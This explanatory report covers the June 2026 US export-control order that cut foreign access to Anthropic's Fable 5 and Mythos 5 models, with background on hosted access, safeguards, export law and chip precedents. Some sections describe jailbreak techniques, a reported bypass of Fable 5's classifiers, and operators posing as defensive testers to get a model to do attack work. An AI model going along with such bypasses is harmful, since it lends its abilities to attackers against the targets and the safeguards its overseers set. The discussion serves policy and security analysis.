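# Sudden National Restrictions on Access to AI Models and the Case for Prior Consultation

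## What it means for a government to restrict access to an AI model

An access restriction is a government measure that stops a group of people from using an AI model they could otherwise use. The group may be the residents of one country, foreign nationals wherever they live, or everyone not on a list of approved organisations. Such measures matter most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A few companies in the United States and China make these models, and most of the world uses them over the internet. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the American company Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called this the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier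 model.

What a government can achieve with an order like that depends first of all on where the model runs.

### Hosted access and model weights

In practice, a trained model is a large file of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, which determine how the model turns a request into a reply. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

Most users of an AI model never have a copy of it. They have hosted access, which means that the model runs on the provider's computers and users receive only its answers. They send requests through a chat application or through a programming interface (an API), which lets other software send requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists seven levels of access, from models that nobody outside the company can use to models whose weights, code and training data anyone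 can download. The report uses "hosted access" only for applications and counts API access separately, but the term covers both here because the provider keeps the weights in either case.

A provider ends hosted access by no longer answering requests. After the June 2026 order, Anthropic withdrew both models from all its users within hours, as the law professor Alan Rozenshtein recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). But users keep the answers they have already received, and a group that has sent a model a huge number of questions can train its own model on the answers. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains this process, which is usually called distillation. Anthropic has often warned that foreign laboratories such as the Chinese company DeepSeek have extracted abilities from its models in this way.

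Once a company publishes a model's weights, making the model "open-weight", people can download and share copies that neither the developer nor any government can recall. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the risks of such a model as spreading "internationally and irreversibly". A government therefore has to act before release to restrict an open-weight model, whereas it can restrict a hosted model at any time.

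The same permanence appeals to anyone who fears being cut off. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own machines keeps its patients' data in the building, and no foreign ministry can turn the model off. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, therefore recommend open-weight models as one hedge for states that have no frontier developer of their own. Relying on these models means giving up some capability. Woodward and Rogoyski report a British and American government test from July 2026 in which the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 completed a simulated 32-step break-in to a company network in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven of ten.

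### Safeguards, jailbreaks and software flaws

Safeguards are measures that keep a model from doing harm. Developers build some into the weights by training the model to refuse certain requests. Others are programs on the provider's servers that screen the model's inputs and outputs.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, share the same weights. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Fable 5 has extra classifiers, programs that detect requests about subjects such as cybersecurity or biology and pass them to an older, weaker model. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the general public. It lifted the relevant safeguards in Mythos 5 and gave that version only to a small number of trusted partners, which are organisations or countries with access to a model that is closed to others. Governments can also create trusted partners. When the Commerce Department partly relaxed its order on 26 June 2026,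 it exempted a list of named organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

Safeguards on a server apply only to requests that pass through it. Someone who has the weights can run the model without those safeguards and can retrain it not to refuse requests. This is why Bengio and colleagues consider safeguards much easier to remove from open-weight models.

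Users of a hosted model have to work from outside to get it to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Methods for doing this are called jailbreaks. Bengio and colleagues describe some that need no programming skill, such as writing the forbidden request in Morse code, translating it into a language that was rare in the training data, or splitting it into harmless-looking questions across several conversations. Developers train their models against known jailbreaks, but attackers keep finding new ones. One project collected more than 60,000 different examples of successful attacks.

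In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic distinguishes universal jailbreaks, which unlock a wide range of forbidden abilities, from narrow ones, which yield some information in specific circumstances. The company suspects that no provider can currently prevent every jailbreak. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, having just lost two products over a reported jailbreak, but independent evidence on attacks also suggests this. Knowing that someone has jailbroken a model is therefore not enough to judge the danger, which depends on how much the method unlocks and whether other models give the same help without it.

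Cybersecurity is the field where this has caused the most trouble, because finding a flaw in software is the first step in both repairing and exploiting it. A capable model can read a program's code, identify possible flaws, test them and report the results, sometimes with a working attack attached. The wording of a request often doesn't show whether it comes from the software's maker or a criminal. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that in the espionage campaign Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, the operators presented their work to the model as defensive testing, then used it for an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work against roughly thirty targets.

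There is also evidence of large benefits to defenders. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, studied Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic gave selected large US firms early access to a model that finds security flaws in April 2026. Compared with Chinese and Russian technology firms, which had no access, these firms more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds. However, Anthropic chose the firms, and outsiders had only weaker public models, so the study measures the value of a head start for defenders, not what happens when attackers have the same model.

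Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, come closer to answering that question. They tested AI models on attacking and repairing software in five environments that had never been public, so the models could not have seen the answers in training. Repair scores were higher than attack scores in two environments and lower in three. In 92 of 524 test intervals, another attack succeeded after the defence had stopped the first. These figures show no general advantage for either side, and a government that closes such a model to a whole population takes a tool from its defenders as well as its attackers.

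### Export controls

An export control is a law that requires government permission, called a licence, to send certain goods, software or technology to foreigners. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers the controls on civilian items that also have military uses under the Export Administration Regulations. According to BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions to Export Licensing Requirements*, whether a shipment needs a licence depends on what the item is, which country it is going to, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

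US law treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the country as an export to that person's home country, and calls it a deemed export. If a Brazilian engineer on a temporary visa opens a controlled design file in a Texas office, the employer has exported the design to Brazil. BIS's *Deemed exports* states that the rule does not apply to permanent residents or naturalised citizens, and that for a person with several nationalities the most recent one generally counts. It is legally disputed whether typing a question into a hosted model and reading the reply is an export of any kind.

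Normally an agency that wants a new control publishes a draft rule and invites comments. BIS can act faster by sending an "is-informed" letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement on only the company that receives it, without public rulemaking. BIS (2024) explains that each letter specifies the items or activities it covers, how to apply for a licence and the policy officials will use to judge applications. A company that ignores the letter faces the same administrative or criminal penalties as for any other breach. The company can apply for a licence, but until it gets one, the letter has the effect of a ban.

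Such a letter can cover items that were not controlled the day before. BIS sent letters to chip companies in 2022, before issuing its general rule on chip exports to China that October. Export Compliance Daily (2023) reported that the use of these letters was growing and quoted the objection that none of the items in them appear on the public control list. A competitor or a foreign customer may have no way of knowing that a requirement exists.

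### Measures that resemble an access restriction

Companies sometimes refuse customers without a government order. Anthropic does not offer its services in China or Russia, and in September 2025 it extended the exclusion to companies majority-owned by entities in unsupported regions, wherever they operate. Mosk calls this restriction "private rather than governmental", while noting that it distributes a strategic technology along geopolitical lines much as an export control would. An engineer in Shanghai is denied access either way. But the company can change its terms when it likes, its competitors need not follow, and no public authority has to account for the decision. The distinction between private and governmental restrictions is less clear when a company withdraws a model at the request of officials who could order it to do so.

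Government limits on chips restrict the hardware needed to train a model or run it on one's own premises, rather than access to the model itself. People in a country that cannot buy the chips may still use a hosted model over the internet, while having plenty of chips does not prevent a country from suddenly losing access to a hosted model. Rozenshtein writes that until June 2026, export control law as it applied to AI consisted almost entirely of rules on chips.

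A government can restrict access to an AI model in two directions. In an outbound restriction, a state withholds its own firms' model from people elsewhere, or from foreigners at home. A ban on using a foreign model is an inbound restriction, because it keeps the model out of the country. The legal powers also differ. The Harvard Law Review points out that the US executive order on foreign threats to information and communications technology was designed to target imports and fits badly as a basis for withholding an American model from others.

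Any state can impose an inbound restriction, but only what Woodward and Rogoyski call producer states, in practice the United States and China, can impose an outbound one. The "dependent states" use what these two make. People who lose a foreign model because their own government banned it can challenge the ban through their own courts and elections. If another country's order cuts them off, they usually have no vote there and have to rely on their government to speak for them. The case for consulting other states first is therefore mainly about outbound restrictions.

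### Notice, reasons, published criteria and prior consultation

Critics of a sudden restriction often say that it lacked "due process" or "transparency". Those words run together four procedural duties that a government can fulfil or neglect separately:

- notice: telling those affected before a measure takes effect, early enough for them to respond;
- reasons: telling them what facts and what legal power the decision rests on;
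- published criteria: public tests that say in advance which models or capabilities will be restricted and when a restriction ends;
- prior consultation: asking affected states or developers for their views before deciding, without giving them a veto.

Suppose hospitals in several countries use a hosted model to check their software for flaws. The model's developer is based in Arden, an invented country, and Arden's trade ministry decides to close the model to foreigners. If the ministry announces in March that access will end in May and says nothing more, it has given notice. The hospitals have time to find a replacement, but they do not know why they need one, they have no public criteria for judging whether the replacement will be restricted next, and nobody consulted their governments.

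If instead the ministry cuts them off without warning and publishes the test results that alarmed it, they know the reasons but have no time to prepare. Or Arden may have passed a law two years earlier that closes any model that can break into a certain simulated network to foreigners until its safeguards prevent this. An overnight order that cites this law but keeps the test results secret would meet only the requirement for published criteria. Finally, the ministry may have asked allied governments in January what they thought of closing such models in general, without mentioning this model, a date or any evidence. This is a weak form of prior consultation, and the hospitals still learn of the order only when they lose access.

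In practice the duties tend to come together, because it is hard to consult people about a plan without telling them something about it, but they call for different remedies. Four members of Congress (2026) wrote to the Commerce Department about the June order. They asked in separate questions when officials had first raised their concern with the developer, what the factual basis was, and what criteria would govern lifting the requirement. None of their twelve questions was about consulting other governments.

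A government may also have criteria but not publish them. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, contrasts a US executive order of June 2026, which uses a classified threshold to define which models it covers, with the European Union's AI Act, which gives officials access to models on a published legal basis. A test may also be public but have no stated consequence. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, observes that a US government centre already evaluates frontier models before release, but that there is no published standard for "which findings trigger which restrictions".

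A measure is unilateral when one state decides on it without the agreement of the other states affected. A unilateral measure can be lawful, since national export control laws exist to let a government make these decisions alone. It can also follow consultation, as when a government asks its allies for their views, hears their objections and goes ahead anyway.

It may also have been right to do so. Hoefer would like the standards set deliberately and in public, but grants that a dangerous capability cannot be taken back once it has spread, and that a government may reasonably decide not to wait for certainty. Even Anthropic, in a statement the day it received the June order, wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments. It objected to the evidence, which it considered thin, and to the absence of a statutory process.

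## The US order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, ordered the company to stop giving foreign nationals access to either model without a licence. That evening Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. Lutnick allowed a list of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, and he withdrew the whole order on 30 June, 18 days after issuing it.

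| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The general public | A small number of trusted partners |
| 12 June, about 10 pm Eastern Time | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | More than 100 listed US organisations, once Anthropic reconnected them |
| 1 July | The general public | The listed US organisations, with other partners to follow |

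Reporters obtained all three of Lutnick's letters, so there is little doubt about what he ordered and when. How he came to order it is less certain, because most of the information comes from officials and people close to the companies who spoke anonymously and contradict one another on several points.

### Contacts before the launch

US officials helped decide who could use the Mythos models well before June. In April Anthropic gave an early version to 12 American technology and financial firms through Project Glasswing. It added about 40 US software companies after consulting US security agencies (Herrera and Nolan, *The week that changed AI*, 2026). Foreign governments and businesses then wanted access too. Anthropic sent the US government a list of 111 organisations it trusted, many of them overseas, and the administration approved it.

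Trouble began when Anthropic told officials that it had added about 50 more organizations. According to Washington Post reporting cited by Herrera and Nolan, one was a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a global telecommunications firm when the government asked it to. Other outlets named SK Telecom, which denied any link with China. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If that is right, officials were worried about foreign access before the jailbreak and had some time to raise it with the company and with allied governments.

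The government also knew that Fable 5 was coming. A source close to Anthropic said the company had notified officials of the planned release several times and they had not objected, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had helped attack the model's safeguards for thousands of hours before launch.

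People close to the matter said that agencies within the Commerce Department had tested Fable 5 and approved it for launch, according to *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026), a Financial Times article carried by The Irish Times. No named official has confirmed this. Such an approval would also have been informal, because the executive order on AI that President Trump signed on 2 June set up only voluntary testing. On the government's side, Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites several sources who said officials had warned Anthropic to expect its release to be the first test case for that order. Both sides therefore agree that they talked before the launch, but disagree about what they had settled.

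### How the jailbreak report reached the White House

Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards within days of the launch. Fortune and the Financial Times report that Amazon told Anthropic first. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, then took the matter to the government.

Accounts differ on why Jassy raised the finding with the administration. Two sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that he mentioned it during a call on Thursday 11 June that White House officials had arranged to discuss something else. The officials suggested that he speak to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because AI-assisted attacks threaten banks. Jassy did so the same day, and stressed that he was concerned about the cyber abilities of every company's frontier models.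 But Cai and Haslett (2026), in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours that led the White House to slap*, report that a person familiar with Amazon's discussions told Politico Jassy was answering a request from the administration for feedback. If so, officials were already looking for problems when he told them about this one.

Axios reports that at least five companies besides Amazon contacted senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, but it does not name them. Amazon has said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it does not share the details.

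### How long Anthropic had to comply

By the morning of Friday 12 June, the matter had reached senior White House officials. Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, chief of staff Susie Wiles and others met to discuss it. A White House official told Politico that the administration had shown Amazon's findings to the NSA and that officials felt they had "proof".

They then tried to reach Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Officials say the company told them he was at a wellness retreat, which Anthropic calls "absolutely false". A person close to the company told Cai and Haslett that the request came at around noon, that Anthropic offered other senior leaders in the meantime, and that Amodei was on the phone within 75 minutes. In three calls with about half a dozen senior officials, including Lutnick, he argued that the bypass was narrow, and the officials urged him to withdraw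 the model voluntarily.

Many accounts state that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, but they disagree on when the 90 minutes began. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 pm Eastern Time and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" but giving no further details. Herrera and Nolan also put the deadline before the written order, which Anthropic received at 5:21 pm. The technology news site The Decoder says the deadline came with the order.

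The earlier time fits the rest of the evidence better. Amodei's side says his first call took place at about 1 pm, and a source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the initial call included a request to pull Fable 5 within 90 minutes. That would put the deadline at about 2:30 pm, nearly three hours before the letter arrived. Anthropic finished shutting down the models at about 10 pm, about nine hours after the first demand and less than five after the legal order. The company's leaders had time to argue during those hours, but its customers had no warning.

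An administration official told Axios that talks had already gone on "for hours early Friday", which is hard to reconcile with a first request at noon. A senior official also told Politico that the export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with ...", a remark repeated by IAPP, the privacy professionals' association. The two sides disagree about who was unreasonable that afternoon, but neither describes a process that began before Friday.

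Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review, S&P Global (2026) reported. He said that is-informed letters, unlike licence applications, do not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. The State Department would ordinarily tell allied governments about a measure affecting them, so the lack of interagency review removed an obvious occasion to consult them.

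### The letter of 12 June

Lutnick required Anthropic to apply for a licence before any export or transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The wording comes from a copy of the letter that Bloomberg obtained, on which NewsTimes' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) is based. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for breaking the requirement. It applied until further notice, and he set no test that Anthropic could pass to have it removed. According to HealSecurity's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic had to apply through the department's ordinary online licensing portal and mention the letter in its application.

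The law firm Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. The second covers items at risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the second ground is tied to particular countries, including China and Russia, whereas Lutnick's requirement applied worldwide. Lawyers also dispute whether giving someone hosted access is an export.

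The order covered deemed exports as well as access from abroad, so foreigners working in the United States also lost access, including many of Anthropic's own employees. Permanent residents were probably exempt, since the deemed export rule does not normally apply to them, although Anthropic and most news reports referred to foreign nationals without making this distinction. Axios points out that Anthropic was already keeping its models from foreign adversaries. The order added allies and foreigners living in the United States to those excluded.

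American citizens could legally have kept their access, but Anthropic shut off everyone because the order took effect at once and the company "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time" (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). A consumer service may have a user's email address, payment card and approximate location, but none of these proves citizenship, and a mistake could have exposed the company to prosecution. Andrew Reddie, a public policy researcher at Berkeley, writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) that a total shutdown may also have served a political purpose. He offers no evidence of such a motive, though the shutdown did give American users a reason to complain to their own government. More notice might have let Anthropic check the citizenship of at least some business customers and keep them connected.

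The government did not release the letter, so early commentary, such as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, relied on Anthropic's description of it. Some law-firm notes from those days wrongly state that there was no written order. Reuters saw a copy of the letter on 15 June, and Bloomberg published it on 16 June.

### The government's reasons

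In the letter, Lutnick named a risk but gave no facts to support it. Officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models, according to the Reuters account in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, gave the public explanation on X, as reported in Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). He wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak and that Amodei had refused the administration's request to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks also said that the government had acted reluctantly and wanted Fable 5 back on general release as soon as possible.

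Anonymous officials gave further reasons. One told reporters on the first evening that the models had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had hardened its national security systems, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). Another told the Financial Times that a patch for the jailbreak could end the matter. These explanations imply different conditions for lifting the order. Anthropic could patch a jailbreak but could not secure the government's systems. If the problem was who had access, the obvious remedy was to screen customers, whether or not the jailbreak still worked.

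A China-linked group was also suspected of having already used the jailbreak. Nolan traces this suspicion to unnamed sources in Semafor, which could not establish what evidence the government had. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access to Mythos with it. No official has cited a case of such use on the record, which is telling because one would have been the strongest reason to act overnight.

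A senior official also criticized the company's attitude, speaking to Fox Business of Anthropic's "recklessness". A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access. A source close to Anthropic says it never refused to fix anything and had received no details to work from. The two accounts can partly be reconciled if Amodei declined to withdraw the model within 90 minutes but was willing to repair it, which officials would have taken as a refusal.

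Some observers suspected that the order was retaliation for Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. In March the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The administration denied any connection, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made that denial harder to believe by posting that each passing day proved him right to have expelled the company. However, the NSA's reported pressure over the partner list points to a security concern unrelated to the Pentagon contract, and the available evidence does not show that the dispute caused the order.

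### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic argued that the finding was minor. In its 12 June statement, the company wrote that it had seen the technique identify a small number of simple, already known flaws, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. The government had given it only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak. The company argued that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all releases of frontier models, because no developer can prevent every jailbreak.

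By 30 June the company had tested this claim on other models. Several weaker ones, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws that Fable 5 had found in Amazon's report. Anthropic also disclosed, as it had not in its first statement, that Fable 5 had in one case written code showing how to exploit a flaw. All eight models the company tested, including the small and inexpensive Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

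This is good evidence that the outputs in the report gave an attacker little new, but weaker evidence about the safeguards. A method that gets a strong model to find easy flaws might also get it to find hard ones that the weaker models would miss. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, while administration officials maintained that it unlocked dangerous ones. Outsiders would need the report and access to the model to settle the question.

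One outsider, Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, reviewed the report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. She thought the researchers had asked the kind of questions that defenders ask every day. Dawn reported that over 80 security specialists, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter of 14 June asking the government to end the restrictions. Helen Toner of Georgetown University, a former OpenAI board member, told the Financial Times that the government should expect OpenAI's and Google's models to have similar capabilities.

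In response to that last point, officials told Axios that other companies' models did not reach the level of Mythos and so did not pose the same threat. The order thus followed from the judgements that the underlying model was unusually dangerous and that its safeguards were too weak. Anthropic largely agreed with the first judgement, having said for months that Mythos was too dangerous for general release, so it was harder for the company to dismiss a reported gap in the safeguards as routine.

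### Two weeks of talks and the letter of 26 June

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. They met officials at the Commerce Department the next day, and Cairncross joined them. The talks stalled on Tuesday with the controls still in place, according to Herrera and Nolan. According to press accounts at the time, officials were asking for guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible. By Thursday 18 June, Politico was reporting work on a deal that included a joint framework for judging how serious a jailbreak is.

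Anthropic also changed its negotiator. Co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick and other officials while Amodei kept his distance, which helped reduce friction, according to people familiar with the talks cited in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

Lutnick addressed his second letter, on Friday 26 June, to Brown. He wrote that the work had "yielded significant progress" and that safeguards were now good enough for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. The organisations listed in an annex to the letter no longer needed a licence, and neither did their foreign employees or Anthropic's. Axios reported that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". He left Fable 5 restricted.

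The annex covered more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). A source told Reuters that many were Fortune 500 companies and many already belonged to Project Glasswing. Anthropic described them as organisations that "operate and defend critical infrastructure". These reports did not name them, and Fatimah's *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (2026) noted that it was unclear which firms had been chosen. Wingrove and Metz list Apple, Google, Cisco, Nvidia and Microsoft among the roughly 200 firms that had access to Mythos in early June, but this does not show that any of them was in the annex.

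The government also did not explain how it had chosen the companies. In a Reuters report carried by Hiru News, John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, objected that nobody knew how officials had picked these companies or why they had excluded everyone else. Under the list, nationality was no longer the main test for access. A Korean engineer at a listed American company could now use Mythos 5, while an American at an unlisted company could not, because Anthropic had not restored general access. On the same day, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to partners whose names it had shared with the government.

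### The withdrawal and its conditions

Lutnick withdrew all the controls on Tuesday 30 June. He cited an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. He also wrote on X that officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". The word "approve" is odd if, as the Financial Times reported, agencies in his department had already approved the model before launch.

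The letter recorded three undertakings by Anthropic, which Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, sets out:

- to detect and address security risks proactively;
- to cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- to report malicious activity to the government.

The department may impose a licence requirement again if Anthropic fails to keep these commitments or if "circumstances change", Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters. The commitments are so broad that a company could report every attack it detects and still not know whether it had met the first one. The clause about changed circumstances also lets the department act even if Anthropic keeps them all.

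Anthropic had also added a new classifier, trained with help from the government, which passes the requests it blocks to the older Opus 4.8. According to the company, the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99 per cent of cases. Anthropic also said that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. Anthropic's is the only account of CAISI's view, but if CAISI did think so of the old safeguards, that is hard to reconcile with the decision to issue the order.

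The company then made four commitments that were more specific than those in the letter. It would:

- give the government expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards;
- notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse;
- provide staff and computing power for joint research;
- work towards a shared voluntary standard for the whole industry.

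It was also drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attack takes and how easily others could learn the method. Anthropic had argued since 12 June that Amazon's finding would score low on the first of these. The two sides had no agreed measure of severity when they spoke by telephone that day.

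### The evidence behind the order

The government does not appear to have published the evidence. The public knows about Amazon's report only from Anthropic, Moussouris and unnamed officials. On 18 June, members of Congress asked the Commerce Department for the facts and the technical evaluation behind its finding.

Kessler faced similar questions at the House hearing in July. He would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had called the White House. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said of the order, adding that it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When Representative Pramila Jayapal asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he replied that this was CAISI's role. S&P Global's account of the hearing mentions no document that he produced.

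Such an evaluation may exist. There are good reasons not to publish jailbreak instructions, but a government can release a summary, a date or a severity rating without revealing the method. Without any of these, outsiders cannot tell whether officials had completed an assessment before 5:21 pm on 12 June or relied on the findings Amazon had brought them the day before. It is also unclear why officials withdrew the controls, and Fox Business noted on 30 June that it could not tell which changes or assurances had led to that decision.

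### What users and defenders lost

Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". That figure measures the model's reach, not how many people used it in the three days before the shutdown. Users kept access to all of Anthropic's other models, so most were left with a lower-quality service rather than none.

The shutdown cut paying subscribers' included access to Fable 5 from fourteen days to about ten. Anthropic had planned to include the model in their subscriptions for two weeks and then charge extra for each use, according to Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026). The shutdown ended that period after about three days. When the model returned on 1 July, Anthropic included it until 7 July for up to half of a subscriber's weekly usage limit. Axios points out that the company probably saved money on this, since developers tend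 to subsidise their most powerful models at first.

Businesses that had built Fable 5 into their work had to switch models overnight. Nolan reports that the British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using it, though Carns gave no figures. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order set aside. The restrictions still affected programmers after the order ended, because the new classifier flags more harmless requests, so some routine coding and debugging went to Opus 4.8.

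Defenders had more at stake, because Mythos 5 was meant to help them find flaws before attackers did. The organisations in the annex went without it for two weeks. Nobody has published a count of the flaws that went unfixed in that time. Mosk's study of Project Glasswing suggests that losing access harmed defenders, though the study did not cover this interruption.

Foreign defenders waited longest to regain access. The second letter restored access only for US organisations. The withdrawal on 30 June removed the need for a licence but did not immediately extend access to foreign organisations. Anthropic wrote that it was still coordinating with the government to extend Mythos 5 to its other domestic and international partners, but gave no date.

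## Other restrictions compared

Governments had acted suddenly against AI technology before the June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The United States had cut off chip buyers overnight, and Italy had shut down a chatbot that people were already using. Compared with these cases, the order's breadth and lack of stated criteria look more unusual than its speed.

### Letters to Nvidia, 2022 and 2025

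The closest American precedents are restrictions on hardware. Nvidia designs most of the specialised chips that developers use to train and run large models. On 26 August 2022 the US government told the company it needed a licence, effective immediately, to export its A100 chip or the faster H100 to China or Russia. Officials said the chips might reach military users. The public found out five days later, when Nvidia disclosed the requirement to investors and warned that it might lose about $400 million in sales that quarter.

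The Commerce Department had often used is-informed letters for chips. As Just Security explains, the department usually sends them to stop sales to particular buyers, and often follows with a public rule. But the 2022 letter covered every buyer in two countries. The public rule came six weeks later, on 7 October, with technical thresholds that any chip company could check its products against.

One drawback of publishing the thresholds was that Nvidia could design chips to stay under them. It soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of the A100 with a connection between chips just slow enough to fall outside the rule. BIS tightened the thresholds in October 2023, and Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to comply with the new limits.

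On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence too, and a few days later that the requirement would apply indefinitely. Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion for chips and supplies it could no longer use as planned. Officials started granting licences in August and said they expected the government to receive 15 per cent of the revenue, a payment that no published licensing policy mentioned. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) warns that company-specific controls like this one can change or disappear at short notice.

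In *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, Park (2026) argues that reported disagreements within the Trump administration over the H20 made US policy less credible to allies. Washington was asking them to give up Chinese customers while it debated whether an American company should keep its own.

The letters took the same legal form as the June 2026 order but affected users less severely. A Chinese laboratory that owned A100s could keep using them and only lost the chance to buy more, whereas Fable 5's customers had no copy of the model to keep using.

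### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published a far broader measure, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes it as a new global licensing regime. Companies would need a license to send advanced AI chips to most of the world and, for the first time, to send the weights of the most powerful models abroad. The control on weights applied to models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations and exempted weights that anyone could already download.

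The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen allies, including Britain, Japan, South Korea and Germany, could buy chips with few limits. China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes could get almost none. Most countries, including India, Israel, Switzerland and Poland, were in the middle tier, which capped how much computing power each could import.

The rule would have changed little for most people who use AI models. Mayer Brown points out that it controlled weights but not the models themselves. A company in Warsaw could have kept sending requests to a model in the United States, but it would have needed a licence to receive a copy of the weights. The rule therefore mainly restricted access for organisations that wanted to run a closed American model on their own machines.

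Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) contrasts this approach with "capability tiering", in which all foreigners would have hosted access, but their country would determine how strong a version they could use. The article predicts that the United States is moving toward tiering. The June 2026 order made no distinction between countries and applied equally to a British hospital and a Chinese ministry.

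#### Notice and the European Union's objections

Companies had about four months to prepare. According to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit agency, the rule took legal effect on 13 January 2025, but companies did not have to comply until 15 May, or until January 2026 for some provisions. BIS issued it as an interim final rule, so the public could comment only after it took effect. Nvidia complained that officials had "drafted in secret" a document of more than 200 pages.

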